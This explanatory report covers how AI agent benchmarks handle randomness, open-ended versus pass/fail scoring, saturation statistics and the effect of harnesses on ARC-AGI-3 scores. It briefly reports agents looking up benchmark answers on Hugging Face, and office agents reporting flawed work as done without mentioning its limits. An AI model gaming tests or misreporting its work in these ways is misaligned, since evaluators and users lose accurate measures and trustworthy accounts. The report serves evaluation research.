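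Most simulated businesses mix real patterns with noise in this way. In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed weekend peaks that Backlund and Petersson had built into the otherwise noisy sales. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues describe a similar problem in their park, where a manager can't see how hungry or thirsty the guests are and has to learn from the revenue without overreacting to it.

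Warrier and colleagues' AutumnBench tests this skill more directly. It has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and sandcastles and the strategy game Nim. The agent first explores a world with no reward or time limit, and can reset it at any time. It then faces one of three tests. In one, it has to pick the correct picture for a hidden part of a scene from six options. In another, it has to bring part of the grid into a target arrangement without being able to reset. In the third, change detection, one of the world's rules changes partway through and the agent has to name the step at which this happened.

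Change detection is hard in a stochastic world because an unusual event may come from a new rule or just from chance. An agent gets full marks for the exact step, partial credit for a later one, and nothing for a false alarm before the change.

Warrier and colleagues compared five AI models from 2025 with 517 people recruited online. The people outscored every model on all three kinds of test. However, the human figure is fairly demanding, because 20 people attempted each problem and the researchers took the 80th percentile of their scores to represent someone making an effort. Each model had one attempt.

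Contrary to what the stall example would suggest, the models did significantly better in stochastic worlds than in deterministic ones, while people did about equally well in both. This is only weak evidence that chance makes planning easier for models, because the 17 stochastic worlds are different games from the 26 deterministic ones and may have been simpler in other ways. A cleaner test would use the same worlds with and without randomness. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that adding randomness to a benchmark will make it harder for AI agents.

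People also explored differently from the models. Resets made up about 12.5% of their actions, and waiting to see what happened made up another 12.5%. For every model, the two together came to less than 7%. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before it, far more than the models did. Repeating the same actions from the same start is a good way to find out whether a surprise was due to chance, since in a deterministic world it will happen every time. Warrier and colleagues suspect that people use resets to test hypotheses, but they haven't shown that this is why people scored higher.

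An agent in Vending-Bench cannot replay a week, so it has to separate trends from luck using a single history.

### Two independent properties

Chance and open-endedness both make planning harder in the stall, but neither requires the other. Benchmarks exist for all four combinations.

| | Deterministic | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| Has a finishing level | WebArena | AutumnBench (17 of 43 worlds) |
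| Open-ended objective | TIS-100 Bench | Vending-Bench |

WebArena is a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. *WebArena* (2023) states that its transition function is deterministic and depends only on how each website works. The benchmark's reward function checks outcomes such as whether the agent placed an order. *WebAgent-R1* (2025), which trains agents on these tasks, judges them solely on whether they achieved the final goal, since many different routes can succeed. This is satisficing planning in the textbook sense. Even though the environment is deterministic, the agent can't always predict the result of an action, because it sees one page at a time and doesn't know what lies behind a link.

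TIS-100 is a commercial puzzle game in which players write programs for up to twelve processors, called nodes, that each hold up to fifteen lines of code. Zachtronics, the game's maker, says on its page *About TIS-100* that players compete to use the fewest cycles, instructions and nodes. Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 models the game and its manual and told them to keep improving their programs, with 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle.

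The objective is open-ended because players have spent a decade looking for better programs, and for most puzzles nobody can say that the best one is known. There is also more than one way to be best, since a faster program may need more instructions. Wincon therefore searches for programs that no earlier solution ties or beats on all three counts. Running a program involves no chance, since the same program with the same input always takes the same number of cycles. The inputs do vary, and a new result counts only if the program passes 100,000 tests, which check that it is correct in general.

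TIS-100 also shows that an open-ended objective doesn't always involve investment. A model that tries a slower program can discard it and lose only a few minutes, while the stall manager can't get the $30 back. The trade-off between cash and growth comes from combining an open-ended objective with an environment where today's spending limits what the agent can do tomorrow.

AutumnBench is only partly stochastic. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues classify it as stochastic with a "Yes", which needs qualifying because 26 of its worlds are deterministic and belong in the same category as WebArena. None of its tests is open-ended. Two score 0 or 1, and change detection gives partial credit up to 1.

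Vending-Bench belongs in the last cell because its sales are random and no balance completes the task. It differs from WebArena in both respects, so if a model does well on one and badly on the other, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the objective or the randomness was responsible.

### Turning an amount into a pass mark

One could object that the distinction between open-ended and binary tasks is superficial, because setting a threshold makes any open-ended task binary. If $J$ is the final amount and $\theta$ the threshold, the evaluator scores 1 when $J \ge \theta$ and 0 otherwise.

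Researchers regularly convert open-ended objectives into binary scores. GSO is a benchmark in which agents try to make real software run faster. According to Epoch AI, its headline figure is the share of trials that achieve at least 95% of a human programmer's speed-up. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, an online record of results on seven machine-learning research tasks, also stores each score as 0 or 1.

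The objection is correct in one sense. For an amount in whole dollars that can't be negative, the average is the sum of the success rates at every possible threshold:

$$\mathbb{E}[J]=\sum_{\theta=1}^{\infty} P(J\ge\theta).$$

Adding the success rates at $1, $2, $3 and so on gives the average balance. A single threshold keeps only one of these rates and discards how far each run was above or below the mark. On GSO, an agent that makes a program twice as fast as the human version gets the same credit as one that only just reaches 95% of the human improvement, and an agent that reaches 94% gets the same credit as one that achieves nothing.

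Scoring runs as pass or fail can hide large differences in outcome and change which agent looks better. In the original Vending-Bench, o3-mini increased its net worth in four of its five runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three. With the starting $500 as the threshold, o3-mini has the higher pass rate, but Sonnet has a much higher average net worth, $2,218 against $907. The pass rates differ by only one run, which is weak evidence about which model was more reliable.

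A threshold has a larger effect if the agent knows about it in advance, because it changes which plan is best. In the random stall, never buying leaves the manager with at least $50 in 94.5% of runs. The expanding policy does so in only 90.4%, because it sometimes spends the manager's cash just before a series of bad days. Never buying is therefore the better policy for an agent told only to reach $50, even though expanding earns $66 more on average. If the threshold is $150, expanding is better, succeeding in 37.6% of runs compared with 5.5% for never buying.

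People sometimes care about reaching a threshold. A shopkeeper who owes $50 in rent on day 10 may be right to prefer the safer plan. A pass mark also stops one very lucky run from dominating an average, and it lets researchers combine tasks measured in different units, such as dollars and seconds. These are good reasons to report a success rate, but the final balances are worth recording too, because an evaluator can use them to calculate the pass rate for any threshold later and can't recover them from passes alone.

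## Why benchmarks stop separating strong agents

Researchers call a benchmark saturated in two situations. One is ceiling saturation, where the top scores are so near the maximum that strong agents look alike. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* uses the word this way in announcing a model that scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. On SvelteBench, a test of programming with the web framework Svelte, 31 models are tied at 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 is one of them, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 ranks 71st with 93.3%. This difference is not enough to conclude that Anthropic's models have become worse at programming.

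In the other situation, agents have overtaken the human baseline. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call the original Vending-Bench saturated in this sense, although its net-worth scale had no maximum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini both finished with a higher average net worth than the human player, and Sonnet's average was more than twice o3-mini's. The benchmark could still rank agents that had passed the human baseline, but it could no longer measure how far they were from reaching it.

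### OSWorld and WebArena

On OSWorld, a benchmark of fairly simple desktop computer tasks, some agents score well above the human baseline but still below the maximum. The news site gentic.news reports a human baseline of 72.4% and about ten models above it. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the official results for the corrected version of the benchmark, had a top score of 90.2% in August 2026. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model working without special access to the screen's underlying text, scored 86.0% in a single run.

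The size of agents' lead over people is uncertain because the tasks have changed. According to Epoch AI, a major release in July 2025 updated most of the task instructions and scoring functions, and OSWorld's developers have since changed another 10% of the instructions. Some of the old errors may have made tasks needlessly hard or impossible, so correcting them would raise scores even for unchanged agents. The human score of 72.4% comes from the original tasks, and people might also have done better on the corrected ones.

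The evidence that agents have overtaken people is weaker for WebArena than for OSWorld. In the original 2023 WebArena paper, people completed 78.24% of the tasks and the best agent completed 14.41%. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) gives a single range for four benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld, on which developers reported completion rates from 60.76% to 97.4% in 2024 and 2025. Agents have clearly improved a great deal since 2023, but WebArena's human baseline falls inside that range, so the range doesn't establish that agents passed people on WebArena.

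### How a pass rate loses information

The argument that binary scoring and determinism lead to ceiling saturation has four premises:

1. A pass rate can't exceed 100%.
2. Near 100%, each task gives little information about an agent's ability.
3. Automatic checks make good training targets, so scores rise quickly.
4. Agents can memorise fixed, deterministic tasks or replay old solutions to them.

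The limit of 100% is a matter of definition. The loss of information near it follows from a simple statistical model, in which an agent of ability $a$ attempts a task of difficulty $b$ and passes with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}.$$

This is a logistic model, and its unit of ability is the logit. A small improvement $\Delta$ in ability raises the pass rate by about $p(1-p)\Delta$. The result of one attempt, scored 0 or 1, has a variance of $p(1-p)$. Statisticians measure the information in an attempt by squaring the effect of ability on the pass rate and dividing by the variance:

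$$\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)}=p(1-p).$$

A binary task gives the most information about an agent's ability when the agent's probability of success, $p$, is 0.5, where the information equals 0.25. At $p=0.98$ it is 0.0196, about a thirteenth as much, so if all tasks are equally difficult, an evaluator needs about thirteen tasks at $p=0.98$ to learn as much about ability as from one task at $p=0.5$.

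The effect on a comparison between two agents is just as large. Suppose each agent attempts $n$ separate tasks, and their true pass rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$. For a gap of the expected size to stand out from chance at 95% confidence, the evaluator needs

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

tasks per agent. In every row of the following table, the stronger agent is ahead by the same 0.7 logits.

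| Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Tasks needed per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | about 64 |
| 80% | 89% | about 123 |
| 90% | 95% | about 234 |
| 98% | 99% | about 1,130 |

These are minimum figures, because with this many tasks the evaluator would detect the gap only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly twice as many, or about 2,300 tasks for the last pair. Few agent benchmarks come close to that size. WebArena has 812 tasks, and many newer benchmarks have fewer than 200.

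Agents usually attempt the same tasks, so an evaluator can compare them task by task, which helps but still requires many tasks when pass rates are high. In the most favourable case, the stronger agent passes everything the weaker one passes, and six tasks that only the stronger agent passes are enough to show a difference. With pass rates of 98% and 99%, such tasks make up 1% of the benchmark, so the evaluator needs about 600 tasks, compared with about 36 when the pass rates are 50% and 67%.

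More attempts at the same tasks help less, because they don't show how an agent would do on other tasks. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, gave each model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, Gemini's average score with partial credit was 0.513, but even with 200 attempts the 95% interval ran from 0.363 to 0.662. Gemini scored higher than Opus on partial credit (0.513 against 0.438) but had fewer full passes (77 against 84). With intervals this wide, neither measure safely shows which model is better.

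The logistic model also assumes that the checks are correct, and when agents score close to 100%, a few checking errors can outweigh the difference between them. Steel.dev, which maintains leaderboards for browser agents, notes that the original automatic evaluator for the web benchmark WebVoyager agreed with human judgment 85.3% of the time. An evaluator that disagrees with people on nearly 15% of runs is poorly suited to distinguishing an agent that succeeds 97% of the time from one that succeeds 99% of the time.

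### Training on the checks

A developer can use a benchmark's automatic checks as a reward during training, as *WebAgent-R1* does with WebArena's. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* recommends a set of programming tasks for the same purpose. The agent gets a program that it can run but not read, and must write new code that behaves the same way. The reward would come from many deterministic tests that compare the two programs.

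Scores on tasks of this kind can rise fast. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) tested agents on building 17 web products, nine of them withheld from publication, through a series of 241 feature requests. Across three releases of one model family, the share of public products that the agent built without a fault rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. These results don't show why the scores rose. The models may have trained on similar checks, or they may have become better programmers. A much smaller improvement on the withheld products would suggest training on the public ones.

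Training on checks may speed up saturation, but this problem isn't specific to binary scoring. Vetto values its tests because they reward partial progress. An agent that gets only a single 0 or 1 after a thousand steps has much less to learn from, particularly if it never succeeds. A developer could also train an agent on the balance of a simulated shop, but that balance can keep rising with further training, while a pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

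### Memorised and replayed solutions

Agents sometimes get answers without solving the task. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) made 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks and used language models to help inspect the logs for four of them. Some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and looked up the correct answer. The researchers also discarded the results of a harness for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, after finding data leakage in the harness.

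An agent can look up an answer as long as the task stays fixed and somebody has published the solution. Replaying a recorded sequence of actions also requires the environment to respond as it did before. Randomness in the environment therefore makes a stored sequence less useful, but it doesn't prevent an agent from looking up the fixed answer to a fixed question.

Designers can also change the tasks. *HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026) asks agents to do office work under company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. Each of the 65 tasks alters the rules and thresholds that decide the grade, so no two tasks share the same policy. The best of thirty model configurations passed 36.2% of attempts, far below the maximum, even though grading is deterministic and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. This doesn't show that altering the handbooks kept scores down, since the tasks may be hard for other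 reasons. A comparison with unaltered handbooks that the models had already seen would separate the two explanations.

Having seen a task in training may also help a model less than expected. Vetto notes that some of the public programs in its benchmark were probably in models' training data, but that a model may still be unable to reconstruct the code from the program's behaviour.

Models can reach a benchmark's ceiling without having memorised its tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built 52 new tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, and found that the leading models had already reached the top scores before it could release the tasks as a benchmark (*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*, 2026).

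### Partial credit at the ceiling

In the office tasks, the agent receives a short brief and some files. It sees only screenshots of the browser and has to click and type like a person, without direct access to the files or their text. A program then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%.

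Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder by revising them until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and expanding the parts that had caused agents trouble. None of these changes produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. The remaining ranking depended on two tasks in which the agent must follow a drawn line. These two tasks accounted for all of Opus's lost points and more than 90% of Astra's. On the other 50 tasks, the four leading models scored between 99.5% and 100%.

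The logistic model helps explain why such an uneven benchmark ranks agents badly. If an agent always passes 50 binary tasks and passes two others half of the time, its average is 98%, but all the information about its ability comes from the two uncertain tasks. Adding more tasks like the 50 easy ones would bring the average closer to 100% without adding any information about ability.

Cost still separated the models. In the browser, Terra and Opus had the same average score, but an attempt cost about $0.17 with Terra and $2.90 with Opus. The scores also didn't show whether agents disclosed the limits of their work, which matters in an office. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limit.

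Scores can reach their ceiling sooner with partial credit than with binary completion. When both use the same checks, an incomplete run can earn points only under partial credit, so the average partial-credit score is at least as high as the pass rate.

In Catasta's results, the three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans for their web products, but at most 65% of their builds passed every plan. There are 544 plans for 17 products, or 32 per product on average. If each plan passed independently with probability 0.98, a whole build would pass about 52% of the time ($0.98^{32}$). With a probability of 0.99, it would pass about 72% of the time, so a difference of one percentage point on individual plans becomes about twenty points on whole builds.

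This makes differences between agents much easier to see, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed to confirm them. Under the same assumption of independence, separating agents whose builds pass 52% and 72% of the time takes about 43 builds per agent, or nearly 1,400 test plans, compared with about 1,130 plans to separate agents that pass 98% and 99% of individual plans. A better reason to use the strict score is that a customer who wants a working product has little use for one in which only 31 of 32 parts work.

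An easier way to make a pass rate stricter is to require repeated success. Artificial Analysis does this for a set of 80 data-analysis tasks, counting a task as solved only if the model answers correctly in all five attempts. This penalises unreliable agents, but it adds little when an agent fails consistently, because the evaluator learns most of what there is to know from the first attempt. In the office tasks, between 29% and 54% of four models' losses were on items that the model got wrong every time.

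### Harder tasks under the same rule

OSWorld's developers responded to rising scores by lengthening the tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) presents 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours for a skilled person, compared with about two minutes in the original. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, emails, bank records and an old company website, and while it is working, a new email changes what it needs to do.

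Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the corrected version of the original benchmark but completed 20.6% of tasks on the new one, where it was still the best agent tested. Both figures use binary completion, so the benchmark became hard again without abandoning pass-or-fail scoring. The cause of the drop is less clear, because the new tasks are longer, involve more applications and sometimes change while the agent works. Testing whether a changing environment matters by itself would require holding task length and the number of applications constant.

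XLANG Lab considers binary scoring too coarse for tasks this long, so the benchmark also gives partial credit for checkpoints, which average 27 per task. Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% on this measure. On the longest tasks, completion fell towards zero while partial scores remained high.

Later results suggest that partial-credit scores will again approach the maximum before strict completion scores do. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% on strict completion. Sai, an agent from Simular, has 73.0% and 28.25%. The two differ by about 5 points with partial credit and 13 on strict completion. Anthropic changed tasks and grading for the Fable run, and Simular, which reported Sai's score, is a co-author of the benchmark, so these figures may not show which agent is better. Still, both agents have much more room to improve on the strict score.

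### Scores at the floor

A benchmark also fails to separate agents when nearly all of them score zero. The information formula is symmetrical, so pass rates of 1% and 2% are as hard to tell apart as 98% and 99%. Making binary tasks longer usually causes this problem.

One example from December 2026 is *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026), a benchmark of 32 everyday projects collected from people with diverse backgrounds and set in a simulated world of 70 web applications. A project can take thousands of steps, and its later stages depend on earlier decisions, calculations and files. On average, 195 criteria determine whether the agent has done its subtasks properly.

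No combination of model and harness completed a whole project. An agent that attempts each of the 32 projects once and fails every time could still have a true completion rate as high as about 9% (at 95% confidence), so agents of noticeably different ability can all score zero. Counting completed subtasks reveals some of these differences. The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a more capable one, but scored zero on whole projects with both.

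Chua also gave agents some of the subtasks in isolation, with the same scoring criteria, and they did substantially better than within complete projects. A designer could therefore raise scores above the floor by splitting up the projects. The resulting benchmark would separate agents better, but it would no longer test whether they can carry a decision through a long project, which was the original benchmark's purpose.

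A demanding standard can also keep a short list of real work tasks from separating strong agents. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities, so that result alone doesn't distinguish the best of the six from the worst.

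In competitive games, the evaluator can move agents' scores away from 0% or 100% by changing the opponents. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave models an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Against three of the strongest programs written by people, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its games. Against a wider range of opponents, three models ranked behind it won between 37% and 39%. Even if each game counts only as won or not won, which limits the average to 100%, the evaluator can keep scores from staying near that maximum as long as stronger opponents exist.

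### The same programs scored in two ways

The comparisons so far differ in their tasks as well as their scoring. TIS-100 Bench avoids the difference in tasks by scoring the same programs on both whether they solve the puzzle and how good they are. Its puzzles are deterministic, so chance in the environment can't explain why one score separates the models better than the other.

Wincon used 55 puzzles: all 47 from the game and eight from tournaments run by its players. Each of the 16 models had one scored attempt per puzzle and no access to the public leaderboard where players post their results. A puzzle counts as solved if the model's program works. A second score, record proximity, measures how close the model came to the players' records, with 100 for matching them. Those records are a human ceiling, a baseline taken from the best human play found.

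Wincon also counts new frontier points, which are programs that no player's program ties or beats on all three of speed, instructions and nodes. For this count, it compared the models' programs with a copy of the leaderboard from October 15, 2026. The following table shows the eight models with the most new points.

| Model | Puzzles solved (of 55) | Record proximity | Puzzles with new frontier points |
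|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55 | 77.2 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55 | 78.0 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54 | 76.2 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53 | 69.9 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54 | 75.6 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52 | 70.2 | 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 52 | 64.6 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53 | 66.0 | 1 |

These eight models are almost indistinguishable by the number of puzzles they solved. GPT-6 Astra solved all 55 and Sonnet 5.5 missed two. If the two models were equally good and the failures were random, the same model would have both failures about half of the time. The two models are eight points apart on record proximity. Even if each unsolved puzzle counted as zero, Sonnet's two failures would account for only about three of those points, so most of the gap must come from puzzles that both models solved.

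The two rankings also differ. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved one more puzzle than Fable 5.1, but Fable came closer to the records and found new frontier points on five puzzles to Flash's one. Sonnet solved as many puzzles as Flash and did much better on both other measures. Wincon concludes that solving and optimising are different skills. However, a difference of one puzzle is too small to show that Flash is better at solving, so the evidence for two separate skills is weaker than the evidence that the graded score reveals differences the binary score misses.

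The graded score didn't separate the top two models, because the 95% interval for Astra's 0.8-point lead over Opus 5.5 runs from −0.7 to +2.4, which includes zero. Other measures favored different models. Opus found 72 new frontier points to Astra's 32, while Astra led in all six versions of a measure of how much of the possible trade-off between speed and size its programs covered. An open-ended objective leaves room for a better agent to score higher, but two agents can still be about equally good, or good at different things.

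The models found 133 new frontier points on 18 of the puzzles, including three speed records. They couldn't have copied these from the players' leaderboard, since no program there was as good on all three measures. The rest of their performance may come partly from memory, because players' techniques have been public for years and could have been in the training data. Fixed, deterministic puzzles can evidently still produce new results when the objective goes beyond a working program.

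The records change over time. Within days, players had taken up the models' programs and improved on most of them. An agent tested against the updated leaderboard would have to write better programs to get the same record proximity, so comparing scores over time requires knowing which version of the records each score was measured against.

Optimisation contests show the same contrast, though in less detail. *ALE-Bench* (2025) uses problems such as delivery routing and factory scheduling that have no known exact solution. According to Epoch AI's summary, *ALE-Bench*, the usual score comes from a method like chess Elo ratings. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* instead records only whether the contest system accepted each submission, and the leading models score between 99.5% and 100% on that measure. An accepted delivery route may still be much longer than the best known one.

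## ARC-AGI-3: a graded score with a maximum

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how far AI is from general intelligence, released it in March 2026. The games are deterministic, and agents receive a graded score relative to human performance. The leading agents went from under 1% to almost exactly 100% within six months, so a graded score is not enough to keep a benchmark from saturating.

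The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games. On each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and makes one move, such as pressing one of five keys, clicking on a cell or undoing the previous move. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. The games rely on ideas like symmetry, gravity and colliding objects, and avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes win it, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

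The prompt tells the agent only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, which is a binary objective. The evaluator also counts the agent's moves, but the models aren't told this, as OpenAI points out in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

The foundation published 25 of the games and withheld 110. It uses half of the withheld games to produce official scores for commercial models and the other half for a competition. The withheld games are harder than the public ones and were designed to differ from them.

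### How moves become a score

The metric is Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. Let $h_l$ be the number of actions in the human baseline for level $l$, and $a_l$ the number the agent used. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a completed level scores

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right),$$

and an uncompleted level scores 0. (The formula printed in the April version of the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text also gives 115% as the maximum.) The following table shows the result for a level with a human baseline of 10 actions.

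| Agent's actions | Squared ratio | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 123% | 115% |
| 5 | 400% | 115% |

Without the squaring, an agent that took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 50%, which the foundation considers too generous. The cap limits the effect of shortcuts. If an agent found a two-action exploit on a level that takes people 20 actions, the squared ratio would be 10,000%. An agent that uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline already reaches the cap.

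The 1% score in the example could not occur in an official run, at least under the rules in the April paper. To save money, the foundation stops a run once the agent has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. An agent that needed 100 actions would therefore score 0 on that level, and the lowest score above 0 is 4%.

Only moves that affect the game count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes this as free internal computation, since an agent can consider a thousand plans and only the moves in the one it carries out are counted. Exploration uses actions too, so the score depends on both how quickly the agent learns the rules and how well it plans once it knows them.

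Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the game score is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\;\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1/21 to 6/21. An agent that completes only the first five can't score more than 15/21, or 71%, however few actions it uses. The benchmark score is the average over all games, so its maximum is 100%.

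Because an agent can score more than 100% on a level, high scores on some levels can make up for a low score on another. Suppose an agent reaches the cap on the first five levels but takes 63 actions on the last, where the baseline is 50. It scores 63% on that level, but its weighted average is just over 100%, so it gets full marks for the game. If level scores were capped at 100%, it would get 89%.

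### Whose moves set the baseline

To measure the baseline, the foundation invited members of the public to 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. Participants had one attempt at each game, limited to 30 minutes, and received the same prompt as the models. The paper reports 486 participants and 414 candidate games. Roughly ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

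People can therefore solve 100% of the games, as the foundation states, but not every person can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, 145 of which (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of fourteen finished another. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score about 48%. An agent with that score would match an average member of the public, even though the human baseline is 100% by definition.

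At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best performance among ten first-time players. That is a strong result, and different people could place second on different levels, so the combined baseline was harder to match than almost any one person's playthrough. This made it a questionable standard for a benchmark meant to compare AI with ordinary people.

In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player among those who completed the level, citing luck as the reason. In at least one game, players had to guess at an early choice, and a wrong guess could put the lowest action count out of reach. A lucky run could therefore set a baseline that equally good players couldn't match. ARC Prize also raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%, because players who comfortably beat the baseline on all but one level were still finishing below 100%.

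According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. The effect was small partly because the median player is also the second-best player when only two or three people complete a level. (When an even number complete it, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two in the middle.) In five of the 25 public games, no more than three people finished the last level, which carries the most weight, so its baseline would have stayed the same. On a level that ten people completed, the baseline moved from the second-best player to the sixth-best.

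Half a point is minor for people who average nearly 50%, but it was as much as the best model's entire score at launch. The change of baseline can matter more for stronger agents. If the second-best player took 40 actions on a level and the median player took 50, an agent that took 50 would score 64% under the old baseline and 100% under the new one.

Even the median is a somewhat selective standard, because players who gave up don't count towards the levels they never finished. By the last level of a hard game, the baseline comes from the few people good enough to get there.

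### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, at 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores began to rise quickly in July. The table below combines the dates and scores in ARC Prize's *Results* with its separate figures for the two harnesses it now uses.

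| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 5's score may understate what it could do, since ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that there was time to test it only at high reasoning effort, at least one step below the maximum.

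The foundation published the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56% and that the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Competitors had to submit programs that run offline on limited hardware, so they couldn't call the leading commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available language model running for nine hours on a single graphics card. Its agents used short batches of moves to test guesses about a game, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files.

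### What the harness changed

The two harnesses differ in how much of its earlier work a model can use. OpenAI began looking into this because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on puzzle games that ordinary people can finish. It traced much of the poor performance to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only the record of moves and some brief notes. The model therefore had to work the game out again each turn.

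The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 frames, but people take about 50 moves to complete the sixth level of one public game.

OpenAI then ran the same model with two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier thinking in the conversation, and compaction replaces a long history with a summary instead of deleting the oldest part. With both on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

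ARC Prize at first defended its harness, saying that official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to the news site The Decoder. By September, ARC Prize was reporting results both with and without these settings. In its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write, while the "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

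ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapter, they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the runs were cheaper at every level. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

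Scores on the same games, computed with the same formula, were thus saturated with the providers' harnesses but still informative with the standard one. The three most recent models in the table are within 2.5 points of one another with their providers' harnesses and more than 31 points apart with the standard one. GPT-6.2 Astra leads in one column and Fable 5.2 in the other.

ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the minimal harness, and a shared interface makes it easier to compare companies' models. But the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. The people in the test centre could remember why they had made their last move, and the standard harness removes most of that memory from a model. The adapter may still give the model some advantage, because a stored record of its reasoning is more exact than human memory. Letting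 a model write and run code departs further from the conditions people played under. In a separate test where Astra could do this, it built maze solvers and simulators for individual games, and ARC Prize warns against comparing those results with those of people who didn't even have a scratchpad.

A harness can also make up for a weakness that looks like poor planning or poor perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines scores on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation had already played down perception in its paper, citing one game where Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University, although the frames came in the same format. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Two games are too few to settle whether perception limits scores, but they show that a model's failure with one harness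 is weak evidence about which ability it lacks.

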